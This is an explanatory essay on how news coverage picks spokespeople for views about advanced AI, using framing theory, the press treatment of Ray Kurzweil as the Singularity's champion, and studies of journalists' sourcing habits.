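# Who speaks for advanced AI in the news: media framing, the choice of spokespeople, and fairer reporting

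## What does it mean for someone to speak for a view of advanced AI?

News coverage of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) includes claims that few readers can check. Some people say that machines may soon match or outdo humans at most intellectual work, and that this would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Others say that nothing of the kind is coming. AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution is called transformative AI. Some writers call the break it would bring the Singularity, a word with several rival meanings. Researchers, company heads, philosophers and campaigners disagree about nearly all of this, and journalists convey the disagreement largely by quoting a few of them. Readers have little other information to judge by. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites studies in which people without technical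 training understand little about how AI works and rely on metaphors and on cues from prominent figures.

Suppose a reporter has one evening to write 600 words about a company that plans to build superintelligent machines, which would be far more capable than any person at almost every kind of thinking. The story has room for two quotations. The company offers its chief executive, who promises cures and abundance. For the other side, the reporter calls a writer well known for warning that such machines could kill everyone. The story now has one voice for the plan and one against it, and the reporter has decided, perhaps without meaning to, who represents each side.

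### Sources, spokespersons and frames

A source is a person whom a news story quotes or paraphrases, so both people in the story are sources. Researchers who count sources in large samples of articles use much the same rule. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, studied coverage of ChatGPT and similar tools in ten German newspapers and included only people whom an article quoted, directly or indirectly. They call anyone whom journalists consult on a topic an expert "by designation", and reserve expertise in the narrow sense for people who know the subject through training or long involvement. Visibility means how often the news names or quotes a person, and it can be high for someone with little standing among fellow experts.

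A spokesperson is a source whom a story presents as standing for a group or a view, whether or not the group chose that person. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021) studied people who speak for others without being chosen through an election or other formal procedure, and argued that audiences give them this role. An audience may, for instance, attribute their words to the whole group, rely on them to learn what its members want, or invite them to stand in for the group. In one of Salkin's examples, a news anchor stops a bystander after a tornado to ask how the neighbours are coping, and the bystander speaks for the neighbourhood during the interview.

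People can become spokespeople without wanting to. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates objected to the role in September 2017, and within weeks a newspaper headline called him "the laureate of black lives". An audience can also make someone a representative by mistake. Salkin imagines a student from Jamaica whose American classmates know where she grew up but still ask her about growing up Black in the United States. She becomes a representative because what she says will now affect their view of the whole group.

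Newspapers can help present people as spokespeople when those involved know they aren't. During the Montgomery bus boycott, the city's mayor met three little-known Black ministers who had no part in the organisation running the protest, and announced a settlement, though he knew the boycotters' spokesman was Martin Luther King. The local paper went along with it, and the wire services reported an agreement with "prominent" ministers. The AI equivalent is usually less deliberate. A headline that begins "AI researchers warn", above one researcher's remark, encourages readers to think that person speaks for the field.

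The choice of sources is also part of how a story frames its subject. Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the standard definition: to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable, in a way that suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72 percent of participants preferred a programme to a gamble when it was described as certain to save 200 people, but 22 percent did when the same programme was described as certain to let 400 die.

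Frames also work by omission. By Entman's account, American news before the 1991 Gulf War covered a vigorous debate between going to war soon and relying on sanctions now, with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait stayed out of the news because the American political elite had tacitly agreed not to argue for it.

### Three meanings of "representative"

If challenged about the two quotations, the reporter might answer that both people are representative. That could mean that they hold the views most of their group holds, that the group recognises them as leaders and would send them to speak for it, or that outsiders remember them because they show most clearly what sets the group apart.

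An invented club shows the difference. Ten people in a town meet every month to discuss superintelligent machines. Six of them, including Ruth, expect such machines in ten to thirty years and have not changed how they live. Three expect them within ten years and campaign for regulation. The club has elected one of these three, Omar, as its chair. The tenth member, Felix, expects them next year and has cashed in his pension. The table compares the club with the other adults in the town.

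| Member | Share of the club with this outlook | Share of the town | Club share divided by town share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Omar | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Felix | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |

Ruth is typical, Omar is the leader, and a visitor from the newspaper will remember Felix. The last column shows why. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that a trait comes to mind for a group when it is much more common there than in some comparison group, even if it is rare in both. For example, people picture Floridians as elderly. In the 2010 census, 17.4 percent of Floridians were 65 or over, against 13.1 percent of all Americans, a ratio of about 1.3 and the highest for any age bracket. The largest bracket in Florida was 20 to 44, with 31.7 percent, but that bracket was slightly larger in the country as a whole, so it does not set Florida apart.

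Felix's ratio depends on which group we compare the club with. If that group is a convention of survivalists, half of whom have cashed in their pensions, his ratio falls from 100 to 0.2, and he no longer stands out even though his opinions haven't changed.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants judged one group of everyday objects differently when the comparison group changed. They also tested it on survey data, in which Americans exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans. None of these people was choosing whom to quote, so extending the idea from memory to newsrooms is an inference, though a plausible one. The sociologist Todd Gitlin saw a similar distortion in coverage of protest movements. According to In These Times' *In Praise of The Whole World Is Watching*, he likened the media to funhouse mirrors, which magnify some people and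 positions and shrink others.

A reporter can fairly quote Felix, who is a real member with a real opinion, but makes a mistake if the sentence around the quotation claims too much. A reporter who writes "members believe" needs to quote Ruth, and one who writes "the club demands" needs to quote Omar.

### Two questions, four positions

The chief executive and the alarmed writer in the reporter's story both think that superintelligent machines are coming, though a 600-word story may never mention that they agree on this. Fisher and Severini separate the question of whether AI will transform society from the question of whether that transformation would be good. The first question logically comes before the second, since nobody need fear or welcome something that will not happen, yet discussions often leave it out.

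Their example dates from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many eminent people. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. Some had, but others thought the fear misplaced, and others doubted that AI would become powerful enough for the question to arise. The Gulf War debate that Entman described also had a loud dispute within the frame and an entire position left out of it.

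Taken together, the two questions yield four positions.

| | It would be good | It would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformative AI is coming** | Build it, and share the gains | Stop it, or make it safe first |
| **It is not coming, or not as forecast** | A pity, but the forecasts are wrong | The forecasts are wrong, and the aim is a bad one |

The upper row lists proponents, who think transformative AI is a serious prospect. The lower row lists critics, who dispute that prospect, its timing or the way proponents argue for it. Someone who fears superintelligence is therefore a proponent here, although people usually treat that person as AI's fiercest critic.

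*Why They Disagree* (2025) presents the upper row as a contest between two well-known Americans. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to make society much richer and calls the idea that it could destroy humanity extraordinary and highly improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, forecasts that an AI with the wrong goals could improve itself and kill everyone. The paper traces their disagreement to whether arguments about extinction are testable and whether the story of an AI's escape is coherent. They disagree much less about whether AI will matter enormously.

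That shared premise can lead people from one position to another. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) recall in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start the company. They suggest that when a warning such as "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" spreads, the call for regulation gets lost and the prediction excites investors. They offer this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure it, but the case of OpenAI makes it hard to dismiss.

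The table simplifies people's views. Many who fear superintelligence would also welcome it if it went well, so they belong in both upper boxes. Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with the observation that those most worried about AI also think a friendly superintelligence could be enormously positive. A reporter can get a quotation for either box from the same conversation with such a person.

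The rows also have no sharp boundaries. Fisher and Severini distinguish proponents who call the transformation inevitable, as the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge did in 1983, from those who call it likely, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some critics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the projected curve, while others think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead.

### The communities behind the voices

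The earliest Singularity thinkers were loosely connected writers on accelerating technology. They include the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked on the idea in the mid-twentieth century, then Vinge, and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep very capable systems from causing catastrophe. Their gravest concern is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment research, which tries to make AI act on human values, is sometimes considered part of this community and sometimes a separate camp, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of a book by Tegmark, Leonardo Impett finds that the people around the subject include science popularisers and wealthy industrialists as well as AI researchers.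 Others come from the rationalist movement, which grew up online around Yudkowsky's essays on clear reasoning, and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many people in both movements, though by no means all, regard advanced AI as an existential risk.

AI ethics researchers focus on the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions about people. They often have bad relations with the safety community, and *Measuring the Machine* describes arguments that end in personal and very public confrontations. It also warns against explaining the split by money or by one side's lack of morals. Some in AI ethics belong in the lower right of the table, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who have attacked both the ideology behind the pursuit of human-level AI and the optimism about it.

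Sceptics about capabilities doubt that AI will do what proponents expect. Fisher and Severini describe them as a scattered reaction rather than an organised camp, and their arguments do vary. The philosopher John Searle argued against the possibility of non-biological intelligence. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, holds that growth curves flatten. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in 2024, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also distinguishes sceptics such as the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who dispute the current technical route, from economic sceptics, who may accept that advanced AI will arrive but doubt that it will change the economy quickly.

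Company leaders describe a technology they also sell, and their descriptions differ. Lüders and colleagues open by citing Google's Sundar Pichai, who has compared AI to the mastery of fire, and Altman, who has feared it could "go quite wrong". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

Surveys can estimate the opinions of the wider group of people who research and build AI, which two quotations cannot do. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 AI professionals, some in both 2021 and 2023, for a total of 57 interviews. Several wanted tighter regulation, one considered the ethical questions settled, and another admitted to losing interest on hearing the word "catastrophic". The interviewees came from LinkedIn events, so they do not represent the field either.

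The same person can belong to several groups. Geoffrey Hinton did some of the research behind the AI boom, worked for Google until 2023 and signed the extinction statement in the month he left. By choosing a label for him, a reporter can present the same quote as the view of academic science, the industry or AI safety. Kurzweil has also worked at Google.

None of these communities elects a spokesperson. Organisations within them have heads, and Altman speaks formally for OpenAI much as King spoke formally for the Montgomery Improvement Association. King's role as the voice of Black Montgomery was informal, and so is any role Altman has as the voice of AI's builders. Salkin's 2024 book *Speaking for Others* lists four things that make representation formal: a procedure for authorising the representative, a clear membership, a way to call the representative to account, and written rules. The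 AI communities as a whole have none of these. Salkin also argues that only a representative whom the group has authorised can make concessions on its behalf. If a famous safety researcher grants on television that extinction is unlikely, the researcher gives up only a personal position, even if viewers think the whole field has conceded.

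## How did Ray Kurzweil come to stand for the Singularity, and what did that leave out?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, became an unelected representative of this kind between 2005 and 2011. He built a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and later worked on music synthesisers and speech recognition. People who took the Singularity seriously disagreed about what the word meant, but in February 2011 Time (2011) called him the Singularity's "most visible champion".

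### From the book to Time magazine

Kurzweil had been publishing forecasts since 1990. In *The Singularity* (2001), he described the Singularity as a coming merger of human and machine intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted it would happen around 2045, and the book became a best seller.

Kurzweil based the date on graphs. Around 1980 he began plotting how much computing power $1,000 would buy. The amount doubled every couple of years, and the trend held when he extended it back to 1900, long before the transistor. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he counted four kinds of computing technology that had kept up the growth before the silicon chip. He found similar curves for the cost of DNA sequencing and the number of internet hosts, and concluded that technology in general speeds up this way, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

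The book immediately established Kurzweil as a spokesman for the Singularity. In his October 2005 *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, already called him "the primary advocate and educator" for the coming revolution in intelligence.

Magazines were more interested in Kurzweil himself. Kushner's *When Man + Machine Merge* (2009) profiled him in the February issue of Rolling Stone, which advertised him on its cover as "the world's scariest techno prophet". Daniel Lyons's Newsweek profile, *I, Robot* (2009), followed in May. It quoted four people and gave Kurzweil by far the most space. Peter Diamandis, his partner in a new teaching venture called Singularity University, defended the idea. The biologist P. Z. Myers dismissed it as "New Age spiritualism", and a scientist who was about to teach at the university but would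 not be named put it down to a very public midlife crisis.

By a rough count, eight of the profile's 20 paragraphs deal mainly with Kurzweil's career, manner, family and health, or with his hope of escaping death. Readers learned that he swallowed 150 supplements a day, that he had arranged to have his body frozen if he died too soon, and that he hoped to bring back his father, who had died when Kurzweil was 22. Lyons twice mentioned people who expected superintelligent machines and feared them, once as "fellow futurists" and once as experts in the audience at a film premiere, but named none of them.

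The New York Times followed in June 2010 with a feature of about 5,000 words in its Sunday business section. The futurist George Dvorsky, who published *It's not all about Ray* (2010) two months later, wrote on his blog that the feature covered "all the usual suspects" and listed seven of them. Two of the seven, Diamandis and the physician Terry Grossman, had business ties to Kurzweil; Grossman wrote books and sold vitamins with him. Dvorsky's list does not include Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky. The feature's sceptics were the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who thinks that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, and the journalist Andrew Orlowski, who saw the Singularity as a project for the rich. The feature also reported Kurzweil's plans to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect his father. The science writer John Horgan singled out those plans in *Singularity Schtick*,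 an angry reply published in Scientific American.

Lev Grossman's Time article is the most careful of the three. It opens with a teenage Kurzweil on a 1965 game show, playing a piano piece composed by his home-made computer. About a fifth of its 51 paragraphs concern his biography, his pills or his hopes of survival, roughly half the proportion in Newsweek. Besides Kurzweil, it quotes Aubrey de Grey, who researches life extension, and Dennis Bray, a biologist who dissented at a conference on the Singularity. It mentions Bill Gates only for his praise of Kurzweil's forecasts.

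Time also said that believers in the Singularity were not all "Kurzweilians, not by a long chalk". It quoted from Good's and Vinge's writings but presented the two men as Kurzweil's forerunners, so a reader could easily have assumed that all three meant the same thing.

### Four claims under one word

Kurzweil claims that progress in all technology feeds on itself, so performance rises along smooth curves that anyone can extend into the future. He expects machines as intelligent as people by 2029. He estimates that the artificial intelligence created in 2045 will be about a billion times greater than all human intelligence today.

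But a reader of *The Singularity Is Far*, a sceptical blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, objected to Kurzweil's use of the word "singularity" because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals has no special moment. Aaronson replied that Kurzweil also expects the intervals to shrink. In the museum interview, Kurzweil said that a dollar bought a billion times more computing than in his student days, some 40 years earlier, and would buy another billion times more within 25 years. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so his figures imply one every 16 months in the past and one every 10 months in the future. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, starting with one year, infinitely many would fit into two years, and the curve would have a singularity in the mathematical sense.

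The British mathematician I. J. Good made a narrower claim, usually dated to 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument doesn't cover cars, medicine or the price of chips, and it doesn't depend on smooth progress before the first such machine.

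Vernor Vinge brought the word "Singularity" to discussions of advanced AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and considered superhuman intelligence its essence. He saw several routes to it, including computers that "wake up", direct links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. He thought science-fiction writers had met the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended at an opaque wall.

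The economist Robin Hanson uses "Singularity" to mean a sudden jump in the rate of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each switch made growth between 60 and 250 times faster, and took less time than a single doubling had taken before it. Hanson wrote that another switch on that scale would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. He thinks the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human labour, perhaps computer copies of particular human brains.

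The four disagree most plainly about what anyone can know of the distant future.

| | What the Singularity is | Can anyone describe 2099? |
|---|---|---|
| **Kurzweil** | The outcome of steadily accelerating technology | Yes, by extending the curves |
| **Good** | A chain of machines designing better machines | Not from today's curves, since progress would outrun them |
| **Vinge** | The point at which minds greater than ours take over | No |
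| **Hanson** | A jump to a much faster rate of economic growth | Partly, with ordinary economics |

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) distinguishes three versions of the Singularity: Kurzweil's Accelerating Change, Vinge's Event Horizon and Good's Intelligence Explosion. It separates a core claim from a strong claim in each. The core claims are that change is speeding up, that smarter minds would make a stranger world, and that smarter minds could make themselves smarter again. These support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Forecasting 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can forecast that world. It also contradicts Good's claim, because machines that design machines would outpace that trend.

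Yudkowsky complained that people mashed different schools of thought about the Singularity together into "Singularity paste", and the Time article is a clear example. It says that the future beyond the Singularity is by definition unknowable, and then that Kurzweil is "teeming with theories about it". The idea that this future is unknowable comes from Vinge, while the theories are Kurzweil's.

Hanson doesn't appear in Yudkowsky's scheme, but he clashes with it in the same way. He forecasts wages, interest rates and crowded cities of robots a few millimetres tall, all beyond Vinge's wall. His forecasts don't require an intelligence explosion, because machines that match people at most mental work would be enough to set off the growth.

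### One objection, four results

A common objection to Kurzweil is that a curve that has risen smoothly for a century may flatten, so it can't be used to predict the date of an invention. Aaronson makes a version of this objection in his post. He grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential curve levels off eventually, but Kurzweil expects today's trends to continue until they hit physical limits. Aaronson expects them to falter much earlier, and points to transport and energy, where progress seems to have slowed.

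The objection seriously weakens Kurzweil's forecasts. His billionfold gain in the 25 years from 2009 needs a doubling every 10 months and would arrive in 2034. If the doublings come every two years instead, the gain takes 60 years and arrives in 2069. If the curve flattens after 20 doublings, the gain stops at about a millionfold. A modest change in the curve can therefore delay his forecasts by decades or stop them from coming true. His core claim survives, because change can be far faster now than it was 500 years ago whatever happens to chips.

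Good's argument has no such curve. It needs one machine that designs machines better than people do, and after that the outcome depends on what its improvements to itself yield. Yudkowsky put this as a ratio in his interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose an AI makes an improvement to itself of size 1, which lets it find another of size *k*, then another of size *k*², and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the improvements add up to 2 and the process fizzles. If *k* is 0.9, they add up to 10. If *k* stays at 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement is more than 100 times the size of the first, and the growth goes on until something physical stops it.

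A sceptic can attack Good's argument by claiming that *k* is below 1, perhaps because the easy improvements come first. But a graph of computing power per dollar is poor evidence about *k*. Yudkowsky uses other evidence, such as chess programs, which kept improving with further investment after they had passed the best human players. The flattening curve matters to Good's argument only if hardware stalls too early for anyone to build the first machine. Good's own timetable was wrong anyway, since he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century.

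Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the trend in hardware, so the objection counts against his window much as it counts against 2045. His main point is conditional and doesn't depend on chip prices. He argued that if such minds arise, our models of the future stop working. He also described a world without a Singularity, in which hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could no longer automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". This would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

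Hanson partly agrees with the objector. He finds that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and he sees little support in the figures for the idea that innovation has recently accelerated. But he forecasts a break in the trend, so evidence of a steady trend doesn't weaken his case. The objection does apply to his mechanism, which relies on computers and brain scanners becoming cheap enough within a few decades. His main weakness is the small number of cases. He has two fairly well-documented jumps in growth and calls the earlier ones very speculative.

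A physicist who tells a reporter that exponential curves always flatten has given a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's date of 2045. If the story then says that the physicist doubts "the Singularity", it presents the remark as refuting three claims that the remark barely addresses.

Other objections, such as one Aaronson raises against Vinge, don't depend on whether Kurzweil's graphs are right. Aaronson argues that above a certain threshold, every computer can do what any other can, only faster or slower, so a superhuman mind might be no more mysterious than one we could follow in extreme slow motion. Vinge had already doubted this, asking whether a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

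Horgan's main scientific objection concerns the brain. Kurzweil argues that scientists can reverse-engineer it because its design must fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answers that neuroscientists and geneticists keep finding deeper layers of complexity. This weakens Kurzweil's argument and may weaken Hanson's, which depends on good models of every kind of neuron. It doesn't affect Yudkowsky's, since he expects the first powerful AIs to owe as little to neuroscience as the first aeroplanes owed to the look of birds.

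### Complaints from the same side

Dvorsky published his complaint on 23 August 2010, shortly after that year's Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Kurzweil had co-founded. He began by regretting how fashionable it had become to hate Kurzweil. But he wrote that fame had given Kurzweil "unwarranted ownership" of the term. Dvorsky thought Kurzweil's definition was probably not the best one and differed from that of other scholars, who used the term to mean an intelligence explosion. And because the public now treated Kurzweil and the Singularity as the same thing, people who had tired of the man were dismissing the subject along with him. Dvorsky considered that dangerous because he thought the subject might matter to human survival.

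He then offered nine other names to read: von Neumann, Good, Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers. The list undercuts one of his points, because these scholars had no single definition for Kurzweil to depart from. By his own summary, Hanson meant jumps in growth and von Neumann meant something closer to a horizon. The list also includes only proponents, all of them men. Still, it was a good guide to what the profiles had left out.

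A line of further names below the nine included Shane Legg. Dvorsky had also posted a sample of the speakers at the summer's conference, with Kurzweil at the top and Demis Hassabis, then a research fellow in London, at the bottom. Hassabis and Legg went on to found DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Time's account of the same conference mentions an expert on grey parrots, a magician and an android, but neither Hassabis nor Legg. No reporter could have known what they would do, but the case shows that knowing the most famous speaker told people little about who else was there.

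Even Greg Fish, a hostile blogger who debated Dvorsky on the radio that week, agreed with him. Fish wrote in *the subtle love-hate relationship with ray kurzweil* that sober scholars at the summits deserved the attention a "media hound" was getting. He credited the original idea to Vinge, but described it as technological advances accumulating exponentially, which is closer to Kurzweil's version.

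Horgan had made a similar mistake face to face when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. He later admitted that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. When they talked again, Horgan asked how the two differed, and Yudkowsky listed 11 points. Yudkowsky doesn't think Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, can predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. He doesn't expect people and machines to merge on the way to superhuman intelligence, which is Kurzweil's central idea. He thinks the world changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. He had also stopped using the word "Singularity", which by then had too many incompatible meanings.

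Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about danger. He told Horgan that outcomes are not good by default and that it is false to tell people they are heading for wonderful times. Hibbard had raised the danger in 2005, in a review that called Kurzweil's book good. He was puzzled that the pages on dangers (397 to 400) described disasters from genetic engineering and tiny robots but none from AI. Later in the book, Kurzweil wrote that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked which of us, and expected the answer to be the wealthy and powerful.

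Hibbard also found an inconsistency in Kurzweil's position. In the book, Kurzweil prefers an open market to secret government programmes for AI. Yet in the month of the review he had co-written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and Hibbard considered AI much more dangerous than any virus. Kurzweil held that no purely technical defence against a hostile superintelligence could work, because the superintelligence would find a way round it. Hibbard replied that people could design machines that did not want to get round their safeguards, and he wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate other dangerous technologies.

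Kurzweil could fairly answer that he had not ignored risk. In a letter to Newsweek, he complained that Lyons had shown him smiling at the subject, when large parts of his books and speeches dealt with "promise versus peril". Hibbard agreed in a review that Kurzweil had addressed the risks of genetics and tiny robots. The gap was in his treatment of the risks of AI itself, and press coverage mostly had the same gap. Vinge had called human extinction one possibility in a post-human era, and not necessarily the scariest. Good had also been wary. Time printed his best-known passage, which says that an ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but left out the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

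Time reported that the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted to make AI friendly, and that Kurzweil admitted some risk would always remain. But these profiles discussed the hope of living forever at length and mentioned the fear of extinction only in passing.

### Kurzweil's part, and the critics'

The press did not create Kurzweil's prominence. Vinge had given his paper at a NASA symposium and Good had published in a volume for specialists, while Kurzweil wrote the book that ordinary readers bought. He also worked hard at the role. An earlier profile in Fortune reported that he gave 40 speeches in a year at $25,000 each. By 2009, according to Lyons, he was giving 70 a year at $30,000 each, or $2.1 million a year. He co-founded the summit and Singularity University, and he produced and starred in a film of his book. Fish thought his motive was commercial, since more coverage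 sold more books, lectures and vitamins. That may be part of it, though Lyons, who mocked nearly everything else about Kurzweil, found him "very sincere".

Kurzweil also gave reporters dated predictions that others could check, which few futurists offer. In 1990 he forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. Lyons went through Kurzweil's older books and found failed predictions that he called "laughably wrong". Kurzweil had expected the boom of the late 1990s to last through 2009 and beyond, and cars to steer themselves using sensors in the road. He had also said that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, but the fastest that year had only just passed one quadrillion.

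Kurzweil replied that the supercomputer was a few years late, and that IBM was already building a machine of that speed for 2012. If computers double in power every year, as Lyons reports, missing by a factor of 20 means being a little over four years late, so both descriptions fit. Some of his other defences were weaker, such as counting telephones in shirt pockets as computers "embedded" in clothing. His date for human-level machines, 2029, looked wild in Newsweek, but it is later than the earliest date Amodei has given for powerful AI.

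Kurzweil also had reason to complain about his critics. Lyons ended by saying that Kurzweil was completely certain he would live forever, and Kurzweil protested that he had said the opposite, that an illness could kill him tomorrow. In August 2010 Myers attacked him for thinking that the genome alone would reveal how the brain works. Kurzweil replied, as quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, that Myers had not been at the talk and had relied on mistaken press reports. He had told the audience that understanding the brain would take many kinds of study. The genome figure Horgan quotes was an estimate of how complicated the brain's design could be.

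Horgan criticised the Singularity as well as Kurzweil. He called the Times feature a "puff piece" and objected to its suggestion that the Singularity deserved belief because clever, successful people believed in it. He pointed out that clever people believe in reincarnation too. He thought Huebner, the sceptic the Times had chosen, was as "kooky" as Kurzweil. In an earlier essay, which Carl Zimmer quoted in Scientific American, Horgan had warned of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

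Better spokesmen would not have won Horgan over, since he objected to every version of the Singularity that promised superintelligence. But the charge that it is a cult is about the believers, and Yudkowsky told him that nobody can settle an empirical question "by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will long for escape whether or not machines can improve themselves. Profiles that focused on Kurzweil's father and his pills made it easy to criticize the believers, and gave readers very little with which to judge Good's argument.

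In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, published by the main professional body for electrical engineers, devoted a special issue to the Singularity that covered more than Kurzweil's version. Its editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, named Kurzweil as the leading spokesman for "the life-everlasting version" and said that other versions existed. The issue included a guide to who believed what. The editors looked mostly for contributors who had not publicly taken sides, and they printed Hanson on economic growth and gave Vinge the last word. But most of the editorial made fun of people who hoped not to die.

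## How do journalists decide whom to quote?

The editors of IEEE Spectrum's special issue could look for contributors who had not taken sides on the Singularity, but reporters on a daily deadline usually call someone they already know. Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, gives the example of a journalist alone on a Sunday shift who has to produce an article about new dietary guidelines and calls "a familiar name" with well-known opinions on the subject. Time, a Norwegian science journalist who covered the COVID-19 pandemic, writes that reporters often can't judge for themselves whether an expert is right.

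The sociologist Herbert Gans studied how journalists at CBS, NBC, *Newsweek* and *Time* chose whom to quote in the 1960s and 1970s, and published his classic account, *Deciding What's News*, in 1979. Much of what he saw still applies to a reporter writing 600 words about a company that plans to build superintelligent machines.

### From the peg to the phone call

The story needs a peg, a current event that gives an editor a reason to run it today. Here the peg is the company's announcement. Journalists told Gans that stories without one were "evergreens" or "pegless wonders", and editors kept some in reserve that they could drop when real news arrived. A company with a product to launch supplies both a peg and a person to talk about it, while a researcher who has spent a year finding that a method works slightly less well than hoped rarely supplies a peg.

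Gans concluded that reporters' overriding aim in choosing sources is efficiency. They try to get "the most suitable news from the fewest number of sources", quickly and cheaply. With a deadline to meet, our reporter has time for a few calls but not for reading the technical literature.

Reporters turn to people who have helped them before and to names in other outlets' stories. Gans found that journalists trusted a story more once a respected competitor had run it, because a colleague had already judged it suitable. When they needed a new source, they often asked friends for names, and so tended to find people much like themselves.

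Journalists also need sources who reply before the deadline and speak clearly. Television interviewers in Gans's study asked people questions off camera until they had a concise answer ready. Magazine editors tidied up quotations, which one of them called "helping the quoted guy", but they still preferred people whose quotations needed no editing.

Finally, the reporter has to please an editor, who would like a name that readers recognise. Reporters told Gans that when a story came from someone in authority, it was easier to persuade an editor to run it and easier to defend it if anybody complained. None of these steps requires the reporter to find out how many other experts agree with the source.

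News conventions allow a quotation to serve as evidence. Jon Kåre Time takes this point from the media scholar Matt Carlson, who observed that sources can make "direct assertions in ways denied to journalists". A reporter who wrote that superintelligence will arrive within five years would have to justify the claim, but one who quotes a scientist saying so only has to quote accurately. The reporter and the scientist both gain authority, since appearing in the news makes the scientist look important and quoting a scientist makes the story look well founded.

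### What British technology journalists said in 2019

Technology journalists in the UK interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* described the same pressures as Gans's journalists, along with some others. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may not give a usable quotation. One journalist said that broadcasters in particular find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, and then "stick to them for maybe too long".

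Several journalists at tabloids and online-only outlets had to meet regular traffic targets. When deadlines are tight, these targets push them towards topics that have attracted readers before. This does not determine whom they quote, but journalists covering a familiar topic usually quote people already associated with it.

Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. One estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. In the newsrooms Gans studied in the 1970s, by contrast, only secretaries saw the publicity material that organisations sent in, and much of it was thrown away unopened.

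Some journalists also admitted taking quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles. A tabloid reporter said this was "bridging the line with stealing", but defended it because the reporter rewrites the story. A scientist who gives one interview can therefore appear in several newspapers and seem widely in demand to the next reporter looking for an expert.

These interviews show that the habits exist, but not how common they are. The Reuters Institute also found no statistical relationship between how often other academics cited leading AI researchers and how often the news mentioned them. This is what one would expect if reporters chose sources for convenience.

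### What the theories predict

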